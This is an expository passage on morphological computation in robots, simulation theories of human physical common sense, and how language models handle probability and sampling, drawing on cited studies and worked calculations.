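where 2α is the angle between spokes, l is their length, γ is the slope and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The second term in the brackets is what the wheel gains by dropping a little with each step, and the factor in front is what it keeps after a collision. With spokes 30 degrees apart, that factor is 0.75. If a push makes ω² larger than its steady value, 75% of the excess remains after one step and about 6% after ten. The wheel corrects its speed without measuring it, provided it always has enough speed to roll over the next spoke.

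Walkers like these stop on level ground. *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots, built at Cornell, Delft and MIT, that use small power sources instead of gravity. The Cornell robot has no motor at the hip. A small motor tightens a spring in each ankle between steps, and the spring pushes off at about the time the other foot lands. The robot's control program has 68 lines and receives about 20 bits of sensor data per step.

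Engineers compare walkers by the energy they use divided by their weight times the distance they cover. The Cornell robot weighs 125 newtons, moves at 0.44 metres a second and draws 11 watts, which gives 11 / (125 × 0.44) = 0.2, about the same as a person.

| Walker | Energy per unit of weight and distance | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | nervous system |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 68 lines of code |
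| Asimo, Honda's humanoid | 3.2 | computer that constantly controls every joint |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | about 30 lines of code |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | controller learned by trial and error |

Simple control didn't guarantee low energy use. The MIT robot carried a 700-megahertz computer on a body of only 2.75 kilograms, and the Delft robot wasted most of its energy reducing the pressure of its compressed gas. The table's figure for Asimo, 16 times a person's energy use, is a rough estimate based on its battery and walking speed. Scientific American put it at about 10 times.

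The comparison also overstates how much of the saving is due to the Cornell robot's legs, because some of it comes from the robot doing less. Asimo could turn, climb stairs and avoid obstacles, while the Cornell robot could only walk forward. Even when best tuned, it walked successfully in about 30% of attempts, and only one of the foot shapes the team tried worked.

### What springs can remember

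A body can process signals as well as produce movements such as walking. The idea comes from reservoir computing, a way of training neural networks. An input signal enters a large network with fixed, random connections, whose activity carries traces of recent inputs for a while. Training adjusts only the readout, the set of weights used to sum the network's activity into an output. Linear regression finds the best weights without getting stuck in a poor solution. Because the network never changes, a physical object can take its place, and one group used a bucket of water.

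Hauser, Ijspeert and colleagues (2012) studied computation by masses and springs in *Towards a theoretical foundation for morphological computation with compliant bodies*. The springs have to supply memory, because the readout uses only their current state. If spring A keeps half of its displacement at each tick of a clock and spring B keeps 80%, a tap of strength 1 two ticks ago leaves A at 0.25 and B at 0.64. A tap of strength 0.5 one tick ago also leaves A at 0.25, but it leaves B at 0.40. Together the two springs distinguish these taps, which two copies of A could not do.

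The springs can also supply the nonlinearity that a weighted sum lacks. For example, two inputs could each push with a force of 0 or 1 on both an ordinary spring and one that stiffens as it stretches. The ordinary spring moves by 1 under one push and 2 under both. The stiffening spring needs a force of (11x + 4x³)/15 to move by x, so it moves by 1 under one push and 1.5 under both. A readout that takes four times the stiffening spring's movement minus three times the ordinary spring's gives 0 for no push, 1 for one push and 0 for both. This is exclusive or, which a weighted sum of the inputs cannot compute.

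Hauser and colleagues proved a theorem about filters, which are rules that turn one signal over time into another. It covers filters whose response doesn't depend on when the input arrives and that have fading memory, meaning that inputs from long ago hardly affect the output. A large enough collection of different damped springs can approximate any such filter as closely as desired, if the readout is a large enough neural network, which supplies the nonlinearity. The theorem doesn't give the number of springs or the size of network that a given filter needs. For stiffening springs with a purely linear readout, the evidence comes from simulations.

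One simulated network had 30 masses joined by 78 stiffening springs with random properties. It had to convert a figure-of-eight path for a robot's hand into the torques at the arm's two joints that would move the hand along it. Training adjusted only the 78 readout weights for each torque. Hauser and colleagues generated 400 such networks, and even the worst had a mean squared error below 0.001. When they gave every spring in the best network the same properties, its error became 7,600 times larger. With three separate readouts, the same network also emulated three other filters at once.

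Without the springs, the same kind of readout failed, which shows that the memory and nonlinearity came from the springs. But the readout alone was a weak baseline, with three weights per torque and no memory. A small program with memory would be a fairer comparison. The springs were simulated on a digital computer in steps of a millisecond. If each spring took 50 operations and the program evaluated it four times per step, simulating them all would take about 16 million operations a second, roughly a sixty-millionth of what a leading AI chip can do.

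Fading memory also means that a digital machine can match any of these filters to a given accuracy using only the last few seconds of input, recorded to limited precision. Two seconds of a slowly varying signal, sampled 100 times a second at 10 bits, take up 2,000 bits. Gaussian noise limits analog machines in a similar way, so that they can recognise only languages that depend on the last few symbols. A body with fading memory can't keep up a rhythm by itself either. *The role of feedback in morphological computation with compliant bodies* (Hauser, Ijspeert and colleagues, 2012) showed that this requires feeding the output back into the springs.

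### A silicone arm in a water tank

Nakajima, Hauser and colleagues ran a physical test in *Information processing via physical soft body* (2015). They hung a 45-centimetre cone of soft silicone, modelled on an octopus arm, in a tank of water. A motor swung its base from side to side, and ten sensors inside measured how much the arm bent. The motor command was the input u, and the output was a weighted sum of the ten sensor readings plus a constant.

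The arm had to emulate five standard test systems, all at the same time. One of them, NARMA10, is

y(t+1) = 0.3y(t) + 0.05y(t)[y(t) + … + y(t−9)] + 1.5u(t−9)u(t) + 0.1.

The output depends on the product of the present input and the input nine steps earlier. A step lasted about 0.03 seconds, so the arm had to keep a trace of its motion for roughly 0.3 seconds. The other four systems were similar, with memories of 2 to 20 steps.

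The arm was more accurate than a linear fit to the motor command alone on every task and at every input speed. The difference was small on the easiest task, NARMA2, where in one run the arm's error was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ and the linear fit's was 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. The linear fit failed badly on tasks that needed more memory, and the arm also became less accurate as the memory requirement grew.

Nakajima and colleagues then compared the arm with a software reservoir of ten units, one for each sensor. With optimised settings, the software outperformed the arm on every task at every speed. With arbitrary settings, it was often no better than the arm, and it was worse on NARMA5 and NARMA10 when the input changed slowly. The ten-unit network needs perhaps 8,000 operations a second, so a very cheap processor could do the arm's work better. The arm's motor also restricted the inputs, since fast signals made it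 overheat and slow ones barely bent the arm.

Nakajima and colleagues argue that soft bodies can do this processing without extra hardware, because a robot would have the body anyway. This is reasonable for an arm already fitted with sensors. But a robot with no other use for ten bend sensors would need them added, and reading and summing their signals also takes some digital computation.

### How to give the body credit

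A claim that a body does part of the computing can be tested with a comparison:

1. Fix the task, including the disturbances the machine must survive and how well it must perform.
2. Take two bodies that differ only in the mechanical feature of interest, such as springy and rigid legs.
3. Find the cheapest controller that succeeds with each body, trying several kinds.
4. Count what the feature saves, in bits of sensing and control, operations, energy or training time.
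5. Repeat the comparison for other tasks, and subtract what the feature costs.

In *Muscles Reduce Neuronal Information Load*, Haeufle, Wochner and colleagues (2020) simulated pointing and walking with two kinds of body. One had muscles, whose force depends on their length and speed, and the other had motors that simply produced the requested torque. They measured how much information the controller needed for a successful movement. For example, a movement that works with ten commands, each chosen from four levels, takes 20 bits, while one that needs 100 commands with 64 levels takes 600. Every controller they tried needed less information with muscles. In earlier work on simulated hopping, Haeufle's group found that the controller needed 32 bits with muscles and 660 with electric motors.

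Testing a body with several controllers matters because it may suit one and not another. In simulations of balancing a four-link pendulum, Rückert and Neumann found that the best link lengths and joint stiffness depended on the controller. More complex controllers also did much better across the bodies, so a good body didn't remove the need for good control.

The share of computing credited to the body also varies within a single movement. *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* (Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues, 2015) found that the body's contribution depends on the behaviour and on the body's state. A claim such as "this leg does 40% of the computing" is therefore incomplete without the task and the moment.

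A body can also make control easier to learn. *Exploring the effects of robotic design on learning and neural control* (2023) proposes measuring this by how many controller settings work. If one setting in 1,000 works with a rigid body and one in 10 with a springy one, random search takes an average of 1,000 tries with the first and 10 with the second. In a real case, the MIT robot's shape already kept it upright, and it learned to walk on level ground in 10 to 20 minutes of practice.

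### Good mechanics or computation?

Step 4 measures the work a controller no longer has to do. Müller and Hoffmann (2017) argue in *What Is Morphological Computation?* that this reduction usually doesn't mean the body now does that amount of computing. The ramp walker, which they call "pure physics walking", has no brain from which a computation could have been moved to the body, and nobody uses its steps to compute anything.

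Their test for physical computation comes from the physicist Dominic Horsman and colleagues. A user encodes a problem in the state of a physical system, lets the system change, and decodes the final state as the answer. The user must also have a well-tested theory that gives reason to trust the answer in advance. Without this condition, anyone could watch a falling stone and afterwards claim that it had calculated the strength of gravity. The silicone arm passes, or nearly does, because its sensor readings stand for the output of an abstract equation. The rimless wheel fails, although the formula for its speed is valid mathematics.

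A gecko can climb glass because tiny hairs on its feet touch the surface closely enough for weak molecular forces to hold it. With ordinary feet it would fall, however large its brain. The feet therefore make climbing possible without replacing any calculation a brain could have done. This is a problem for equating a reduction in the brain's control work with computation by the body.

The layout of a housefly's eye does something close to computing. When the fly moves forward at speed v, an object at distance D and angle θ from its path sweeps across the eye at a rate of v sin θ / D. An object nearly straight ahead therefore seems to move more slowly than one to the side at the same distance. The eye's light-sensitive cells correct for this by being closer together towards the front, with spacing proportional to sin θ. If the spacing is 1 degree at an angle of 30 degrees and 2 degrees at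 90, and the fly moves at 1 metre a second, an object 1 metre away takes 35 milliseconds to pass from one cell to the next at both angles. The same motion-detecting circuit then works everywhere in the eye. A digital camera with evenly spaced pixels could make the same correction with one multiplication per pixel.

Müller and Hoffmann therefore separate bodies that make control easier, such as the walker and the gecko, from those that make perception easier, such as the fly's eye, and reserve "morphological computation" for cases like the spring networks. In *The body is not there to compute*, Hoffmann (2025) adds that the spring and octopus-arm computers are still demonstrators, not practical technology. He recalls that after a talk on the subject, the researcher Inman Harvey agreed with everything except the name and suggested "morphological non-computation".

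*Quantifying Morphological Computation* (2013) draws the line elsewhere. It accepts that the term may be an overstatement for a purely mechanical walker, but treats the walker as an allegory for human walking and measures the effect within the loop of controller, body and environment. Part of this dispute is about words, since both sides agree that good legs make control simpler, but the choice of word affects what people infer about digital machines. Saying that legs compute can suggest that a robot's processor needs extra operations to make up for them, when an engineer can instead build the robot with similar legs, as the Cornell team did. A robot with poor legs does need more control, and more computing can't give it a gecko's grip on glass.

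### Does contact with the world add computing power?

When a moth hears a call and turns, the turn changes what it hears next. A textbook Turing machine receives all its input at the start and accepts nothing new until it stops. Hauser and colleagues point out that a robot instead has to convert continuous streams of sensory input into streams of motor commands.

In the 1990s the computer scientist Peter Wegner argued that interactive machines can do things no Turing machine can. He reasoned that their next input may depend on their last output and on an outside world that no program describes, so no algorithm captures the whole exchange. Paul Cockshott and Greg Michaelson replied that interaction doesn't take a machine beyond Turing's limits. After any finite time an interactive machine has received only finitely many inputs, and a Turing machine with those inputs on its tape can produce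 the same outputs.

The moth's case shows why the reply works. Its response after n calls is some function of those calls,

yₙ = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

The program only has to calculate f each time a call arrives, not predict the next call. If f is computable, a laptop with a microphone can do this, keeping its memory between calls. If f is uncomputable, the machine must already contain something uncomputable, and interaction doesn't explain where that came from. The world might conceivably supply uncomputable information, for instance through a signal from space listing which programs eventually stop. But a laptop with an aerial could use that signal as well as any animal could, much as a network can read uncomputable advice from one of its weights.

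Wegner was right that the textbook Turing machine describes a robot poorly, because it leaves out time. A robot's correct answer is useless if it arrives too late. This is a requirement for speed, which a digital controller may or may not meet. A springy body that tolerates small disturbances is an analog machine, and Ulmann and colleagues report that such machines can't compute anything a Turing machine can't.

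### Robots that practise in simulation

Digital controllers now do much better than the 68 lines of code in the Cornell robot, mainly because they learn. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many movements and makes those that earn a higher score more likely. Practising on a real robot is slow and breaks parts; the Cornell robot lost about one mechanical component per day of testing. In simulation, a thousand copies gather nearly six weeks of experience in an hour, and engineers then transfer the controller to a real machine.

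Hoffmann considers this a more direct way to find good controllers than measuring the information in a body, because the score can measure performance on the task. The learner can also discover how to exploit the robot's mechanics without being told to. Legged robots trained this way can walk over rough ground and recover from pushes, so digital control doesn't rule out agile movement. However, matching an animal at one kind of movement is still far easier than matching everything its body can do.

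Handling objects is generally harder than walking, because small errors in modeling contact can change the outcome. Suppose a robot holds an object weighing 9 newtons between two fingers, each pressing with 10 newtons. Friction can support at most 2 × μ × 10 newtons, where μ measures how well the surfaces grip. If the simulation assumes μ = 0.5, the limit is 10 newtons and the simulated object stays put. If the real value is 0.4, the limit is 8 newtons and the real object falls.

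A common remedy is to vary the simulated world during training. If the friction coefficient μ ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the controller learns to press with at least 15 newtons, which works on every surface in that range but would crush a ripe peach. A person would feel the object begin to slip and tighten their grip slightly, which requires good touch sensors and a fast response.

Soft material makes a hand's contact force less sensitive to position errors, but it also makes the hand harder to simulate. If a rigid fingertip has a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, a position error of 0.1 millimetres changes its force by 10 newtons. For a fingertip 100 times less stiff, the same error changes the force by only 0.1 newtons. But describing a rigid finger with three joints takes six numbers, an angle and a speed for each joint, while describing a soft finger divided into 1,000 small pieces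 takes 6,000, and the simulator must also compute where each piece touches the object.

Some grippers avoid most of this calculation. Müller and Hoffmann describe one made from a bag of ground coffee, which flows around an object and then stiffens when a pump removes the air. It can pick up steel springs and raw eggs without any sensory feedback. As with the Cornell legs, the tradeoff is less versatility. The gripper can hold an egg but can't crack one into a bowl.

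Large neural networks have recently been applied to robotics too, as vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into motor commands. Engineers hope these models will repeat the success of language models. Hoffmann argues that they treat the robot's body very shallowly. This criticism applies to how engineers currently design them, and a network can take touch signals and a description of the robot's limbs as easily as images. Collecting enough touch data is likely to be harder, because the internet holds vast numbers of pictures and sentences but very few recordings of how hard people press on things.

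## Testing whether common sense runs on analog or probabilistic simulation

Common-sense reasoning is everyday inference about objects, people and events from incomplete information, such as judging whether a pile of plates will topple. Some psychologists think people do this by running a rough mental simulation of the situation. This theory is easy to confuse with three separate claims: that the mind uses analog representations, that it reasons with probabilities, and that it needs analog or noisy hardware to do either. Experiments on people can test how the mind represents a scene and whether it uses probabilities. They reveal much less about hardware, because a laptop can also rotate a simulated object in small steps or reason with probabilities.

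### Turning an object in the mind

The best-known evidence for analog thinking is a timing experiment. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of drawings each. Every drawing showed an arm of ten cubes with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, rotated by 0 to 180 degrees. In the other half, the objects were mirror images that no rotation could make match. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different" as quickly as they could.

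For matching pairs, the average time rose linearly with the angle between the two objects, from about 1 second when they had the same orientation to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. On average, every 60 degrees added about a second. Turning the object in depth took no longer than turning the picture on the page, although a turn in depth changes the drawing in a much more complicated way. All eight people said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other.

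If they were right, something in the mind stands for the object's angle and changes as the angle would if somebody turned the object, which makes it an analog representation in Maley's sense. But other processes could produce the same straight line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation*, Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter tracked people's eyes during a version of the task and argued that larger angles take longer because people look back and forth more often to compare features. A few years earlier, however, in 1973, Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard had shown people a single tilted letter, with no second picture to look at, and asked whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. Response times still rose with the tilt, though not in as straight a line.

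In a later experiment, researchers first measured how fast each person rotated an image, then showed a test shape at the angle the image should have reached by that moment. People answered equally fast whatever the angle, even at angles that had not come up before. This is better evidence that the image passes through the angles in between. In 1989 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of a monkey that had to move a handle at 90 degrees to a light. The direction encoded by the neurons similarly swept from the direction of the light to the direction of the movement.

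Psychologists disagreed about what a mental image is. Stephen Kosslyn argued that images are depictive, meaning that distances within the representation correspond to distances in the scene. He and his colleagues asked people to memorise a map of a fictional island and imagine a speck moving from one landmark to another. People took longer when the landmarks were further apart. Zenon Pylyshyn thought that people store such information as descriptions, closer to sentences than to pictures. He argued that people took longer because they understood the task as imitating a journey and knew that longer journeys take more time, whatever the format of the image.

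Response times cannot settle this dispute, because they depend on the process as well as the format of the representation. A program could store the corners of Shepard and Metzler's objects as ordinary digits and turn them one degree at a time. At 60 steps a second, plus one second for everything else, it would take 2.3 seconds to match objects 80 degrees apart and 4 seconds at 180 degrees, just as an average person does. Another program could use the same digits but make the whole turn in one multiplication, so its time would not depend on the angle. The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that a theory with pictures and a theory with descriptions can predict the same behaviour if there are no limits on the processes each can include. Funt (1983) derived the linear increase in response time with angle from the constraints of a parallel process.

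Mental rotation is also weak evidence about the brain's hardware. The one-degree program changes its representation of the object in small steps, as the object's angle would, but it runs on a digital machine.

### A physics engine for falling blocks

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people judge everyday physical scenes with an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects around in video games. To decide whether a tower of blocks will fall, their model works as follows:

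1. It starts from a noisy percept. Each block's position is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 20% of the length of the block's shorter side.
2. It draws one possible arrangement of the blocks from this uncertainty, adds a small random push about as strong as a light tap, and lets simulated gravity act.
3. It repeats this with new positions and pushes, and uses the average proportion of blocks that fall as its judgement.

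A block stays put when it rests on another with its centre 2.5 millimetres inside the lower block's edge. But if the blocks are 25 millimetres thick, an observer is unsure of each one's position by 5 millimetres, and of their relative position by about 7. The upper block then falls in about 36% of simulated runs, even without a push. In a tower with nine such joints, all nine hold in only about 2% of runs, if we treat the joints as independent. An observer who simulates would therefore be nearly certain that this tower will fall, although it stands.

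People made this mistake in the first experiment, in which 13 people rated 60 towers of ten blocks on a seven-point scale, six times each. They judged one delicately balanced tower to be among the least stable, although it would have stood. The rest of the evidence comes from correlations between the model's judgements and people's average judgements. Four further experiments changed the question, made some blocks ten times heavier, or put the blocks on a table that somebody bumps. In each experiment, the researchers also tested a version of the model that lacked one feature.

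| Judgement | Full model | Reduced model | What the reduced model lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 | uncertainty |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 | uncertainty |
| Will it fall, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.80 | 0.63 | differences in mass |
| Which way, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.78 | 0.41 | differences in mass |
| Which colour of block will fall off the bumped table? | 0.89 | 0.68 | obstacles on the table |

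Battaglia and colleagues chose the size of the uncertainty to fit the first experiment, then reused it unchanged in the second, which makes the second fit more convincing. They also tested a rival theory, that people rely on learned features such as a tower's height, and it predicted judgements worse in every experiment, though a better set of features might have done better. The correlations use averages over ten or more people, so they may hide individuals who judged differently.

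The uncertainty in the model represents what an observer cannot see, such as the exact position of a block. It does not have to come from noisy neurons, since a perfectly reliable machine with a blurry camera would need it too.

### Where simulation seems to fail

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in 2013 that models like this one owe part of their success to the choice of tasks. People do badly on some physical problems that are simpler than a tower of blocks. *Tangled Physics* cites a classic case in which people make striking errors when they draw the path of a weight cut loose from a swinging pendulum, which a simulation should get right. Noah Goodman and colleagues, including Battaglia, replied that independent evidence supported their modelling choices and that the approach does not require people to be optimal at everything.

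Later experiments explain part of the conflict. People were much more accurate when the pendulum was animated and they had to move a cup to catch the weight. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* describes the same contrast in daily life, where people stack dishes in elaborate arrangements but have trouble explaining how gravity works. People may therefore simulate in some tasks and apply mistaken rules in others. This is plausible, but it makes the simulation theory harder to test, since its supporters can blame any failure on rules unless they say in advance when people will simulate.

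Simulation is also awkward when information is missing. People know that a marble in a sealed box will still be inside after somebody shakes it. A simulator would have to choose a box size, a starting position for the marble and a shaking motion, then run many combinations to reach a conclusion that follows immediately from the rule that objects can't leave a sealed box. People probably use such rules alongside any simulations.

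A more direct challenge is that people's physical predictions can break the laws of probability. Ludwin-Peery et al. (2020), a group that included Davis, showed people short clips of a pink sphere falling towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew towards it. Each clip stopped before the two could meet. For eight scenes, people estimated the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass. Elsewhere in the experiment, they saw the same scenes again and estimated the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere *and* the sphere would then end up on the grass. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. But the 60 people gave it an average chance of 44.7%, against 37.4% for the sphere ending up on the grass at all. On average across the eight scenes, 72% of them made this error, known as the conjunction fallacy.

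Counting outcomes in the same set of simulated runs cannot produce this error. If the sphere lands on the grass in five runs out of ten, it cannot land there after a collision in more than five. Using a new, small set of runs for each question would add random error in both directions, but the average estimate for the combined event would still be no higher than the average for the single event. Two further experiments, with 180 and 100 people, varied the wording and the scenes and found the error again. However, *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found it in some new physical tasks and not in others.

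Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, defended the theory by dropping the assumption that people simulate everything in view. If a question doesn't mention the cannonball, a person might leave it out. Let s be the probability of including it, h the probability that it hits the sphere, and g₁ and g₀ the probabilities that the sphere lands on the grass with and without a hit. The two judgements are then

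P(grass) = s[h g₁ + (1 − h)g₀] + (1 − s)g₀

P(hit and grass) = h g₁.

Suppose the sphere is above the hole, with h = 0.8, g₁ = 0.6 and g₀ = 0.1. Someone who always includes the cannonball (s = 1) gives the grass outcome a probability of 50% and the combined event 48%, which is consistent with the rule that the combined event can't be more likely. Someone who includes the cannonball half the time gives the grass outcome 30%, so the combined event, at 48%, looks more likely. If the sphere starts above the grass instead, with g₀ = 0.95, the same person gives the grass outcome 81% and makes no error. So the model predicts the largest errors for spheres near the hole, which is where the original scenes placed them.

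Bass and colleagues tested this with 60 new people and 15 scenes, and the model fitted the errors very well with s as its only adjustable number. However, they took h, g₁ and g₀ from people's own ratings, so the result explains how the judgements relate to one another. A person who made those judgements using rules could leave out the cannonball just as easily. The result does show that the conjunction fallacy doesn't rule out simulation.

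### Judgements from a handful of samples

If people do simulate, they seem to use very few runs per judgement. Battaglia and colleagues estimated three to seven, based on how much a person's ratings of the same tower varied. Fewer runs give more variable estimates. If half of all runs end in a collapse, an estimate based on three runs has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, and one based on seven has 19. The true number of runs may be higher, because people also vary in how they use a seven-point scale, which adds to the variation in their ratings.

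Stopping after very few samples can be sensible, as Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014. Suppose a person must choose between two options, and the probability that the left one is correct could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Someone who knows this probability exactly and always picks the more likely option is correct 75% of the time. Someone who draws one sample and follows it is correct 67% of the time. Three samples give 70% and seven give 72%. If each sample takes a second, six more samples after the first are hardly worth the time unless a mistake would have serious consequences.

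In 2016, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater went further, proposing that the brain draws samples without ever representing a probability. In their account, many well-known errors come from drawing only a few samples and would disappear with unlimited samples. Each sample starts from the last, so the samples are not independent, and the wording of a question can decide where the series begins. A question that mentions a collision brings collisions to mind, so people overestimate the probability of events that involve one. This is close to the partial simulation account and may be a more general way of stating it.

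All the simulation models in these experiments run on digital computers. Battaglia's uses the Open Dynamics Engine, a free physics simulator, and generates chance events with random numbers. If one run takes 200 time steps and each step takes 10,000 operations, seven runs take 14 million operations, or about a hundredth of a second on a processor that does a billion a second. To show that common sense needs analog or noisy hardware, someone would have to find a judgement that people make well and that such a program cannot make, or can make only with far more resources. The general difficulty of probabilistic inference isn't enough to show this, because it applies to neurons too.

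A good fit to people's judgments also doesn't show that the brain works like the software. *Life and Understanding* asks what makes the physics engine brain-like, since its designers took elementary rules from a software library, added random variation and made the calculations rough. Brain scans offer some independent evidence. *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* reports that brain regions involved in physical reasoning respond more strongly to unstable scenes than to stable ones. We would expect this if those regions simulate what happens next, because a stable scene leaves little to simulate. But a region that predicted falls by applying rules might also respond more strongly when there is a fall to predict. *When it all falls down* also points out that physical predictions are likely to be probabilistic whichever algorithm produces them.

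### Programs that write their own models

A physics engine for blocks is no help with a canoe race, where strength, effort, old oars or a sprained wrist may all matter and nobody can list the relevant factors in advance. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, propose that people build a small mental model for each new situation. Their digital version combines a language model, which supplies background knowledge, with a probabilistic program, which describes how chance events produce what we observe. It takes a story about a tournament and proceeds in four steps:

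1. The language model translates the results in the story, and the questions about them, into code.
2. It writes down relevant background assumptions, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and notes which factors depend on which.
3. It turns these assumptions into a probabilistic program.
4. The computer runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the story's results, and reads the answers off the rest.

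For example, the program might give Alice and Ben equal chances of being the faster rower, and give the faster one an 80% chance of winning each race. After Alice has won three races, the odds that she is faster are 64 to 1, a probability of 98%. If Ben wins the fourth, the odds fall to 16 to 1, or 94%, so one surprising result should not change the probability much. Language models that answered without a program sometimes treated a single loss like this as enough to cancel or reverse the favourite's advantage.

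Wong and colleagues compared both kinds of system with people in three experiments on tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the first, 78 people read detailed descriptions of how each sport works. In the second, 80 read vague ones. In the third, 20 read stories with new details that other participants had made up, such as a competitor who took an energy drink. The system with programs generally matched people's judgements about as well as two halves of the participants matched each other. The language model alone matched them less well, especially when the details were new, although the two systems did about equally well on biathlon.

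The experiments used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from 2024, and Wong and colleagues expect leading reasoning models to do better without help. Those models should also write better programs, so it is unclear which approach would gain more. Some programs did not account for the effect of a pulled shoulder on later matches until the researchers gave the system a library of functions for reasoning about time. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) reduces the dependence on any single program by having a language model write many formal models of a problem and taking a weighted average of their results.

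### Probabilities in language models

Language models also give probabilities directly, and researchers usually test these for calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated after learning to predict text, but less so after the further training that made it follow instructions. Calibration alone is a modest standard, because a forecaster can meet it while ignoring evidence. If the neighbour's cat is in the hedge on 10% of evenings, a forecaster who gives it a 10% chance every evening is perfectly calibrated, even though hearing a rustle should raise the probability to 31%.

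In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used problems with known exact answers. The model sees a list of past cases, each with yes-or-no features and an outcome, and has to state the probability of the outcome in a new case. It also has to make decisions that depend on that probability, so the researchers can tell a wrong belief from a wrong use of a correct one. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of a disease, and missing it does 4 units of harm while treating a healthy person does 1. The patient should be treated, because the average harm is 0.7 with treatment and 1.2 without. A model that states 15% and does nothing has acted sensibly on a wrong belief, while one that states 30% and does nothing has failed to act on a correct belief.

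On problems with no features or one, GPT-5.5 made no costly errors when it could reason before answering, and neither did two Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. Errors appeared with three features and grew with five, mainly because the models stated the wrong probabilities. Some of these errors may come from an ambiguity in the task. The problems did not say that only the *number* of features present mattered, and the errors shrank when the researchers scored the answers by a different rule. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often chose badly even on the simple problems. When the researchers gave it the probability, its choices still matched that probability only 87% to 90% of the time.

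A Bayesian reasoner should also reach the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in. Three wins and a loss for Alice give 94% in any order. *Everything Is Prediction* reports that language models only partly pass tests of this kind and that their predictions change with the order of the examples in a prompt.

Training can improve how language models revise their beliefs. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a task in which an assistant recommends flights and has to learn what a user likes from the user's choices. Suppose the user is equally likely to care mostly about price or mostly about speed, and that a price-minded user picks the cheap, slow flight 90% of the time while a speed-minded user picks it 20% of the time. One such choice raises the probability that the user is price-minded to 82%, and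 a second raises it to 95%. The teacher is an optimal Bayesian model that does this arithmetic exactly, and the language model learns to imitate its predictions (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*).

Drawing samples is a separate skill, and many language models are surprisingly bad at it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose between A and B with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It chose A in all 200 attempts, though it gave the right figures when asked to describe the distribution. It answered 42 in 78% of attempts when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of attempts when the range was 1 to 10. People asked for a random digit also favour 7, but much less strongly.

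This matters for researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer opinion questions while playing people of different ages, incomes and political parties. For 57% of the combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer in all 50 attempts. Asking it once for the whole distribution of opinion more than halved the error relative to real survey results.

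The cause is that the model's probabilities are wrong, not that digital hardware lacks randomness. The software that runs a language model normally picks each word at random according to probabilities the model supplies. On some tasks GPT-4o gave one answer about a million times the probability of the next, so no permitted setting of the software could restore a 70–30 split. Models that had learned only to predict text did better, though not well. In one family, OLMo-2, the error grew with every later stage of training, from 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

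More training can partly repair the damage. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, have the model answer the same prompt many times and reward each answer by

2 × (target share − share of the other answers that are the same).

If 64 answers to the 70–30 question contain 53 As and 11 Bs, each B gets a reward of 2 × (0.3 − 10/63) = 0.28, because B is too rare, and each A gets −0.25. Training then makes B more likely. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, training lowered the probability that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave to heads from 68% to 4%. That is still eight times too high, but the training took only one to three hours on a graphics card. A language model that can run code can answer the 70–30 question more easily by generating a random number between 0 and 1 and choosing A if it is below 0.7.

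## Testing whether common sense needs a body

If common sense depends on having a body, a program might judge falling blocks exactly as people do and still lack it. In 1972, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case that common sense does need a body. AI researchers were then trying to write intelligence down as explicit rules, and Dreyfus thought they would fail because people understand everyday situations through bodily skills and needs that no list of rules can capture. We now have evidence he did not, from people born without sight or without arms, and from digital machines that answer everyday questions well without a body.

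### Dreyfus on brains and on bodies

Readers often confuse two of Dreyfus's arguments, one about analog brains and one about bodies. Dreyfus made the analog argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), where he attacked the assumption that a neuron's spike works like a computer's bit. A spike is all-or-none, but a system is digital only if each element stands for a symbol. If the brain instead uses the rate of spikes, as von Neumann suggested, it works as an analog computer. Dreyfus thought the research of the 1960s supported this view, and took it as some evidence against intelligent digital programs.

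The brain's analog processing is weak evidence that digital programs will fail, partly for a reason Dreyfus himself gave. He accepted that a digital machine can simulate an analog computer if a precise mathematical function relates the analog computer's outputs to its inputs. He also warned against treating a person as a "brain in a bottle", whatever kind of computer the brain resembles. So the analog argument removes one reason for expecting digital programs to succeed, but it can't show that they must fail.

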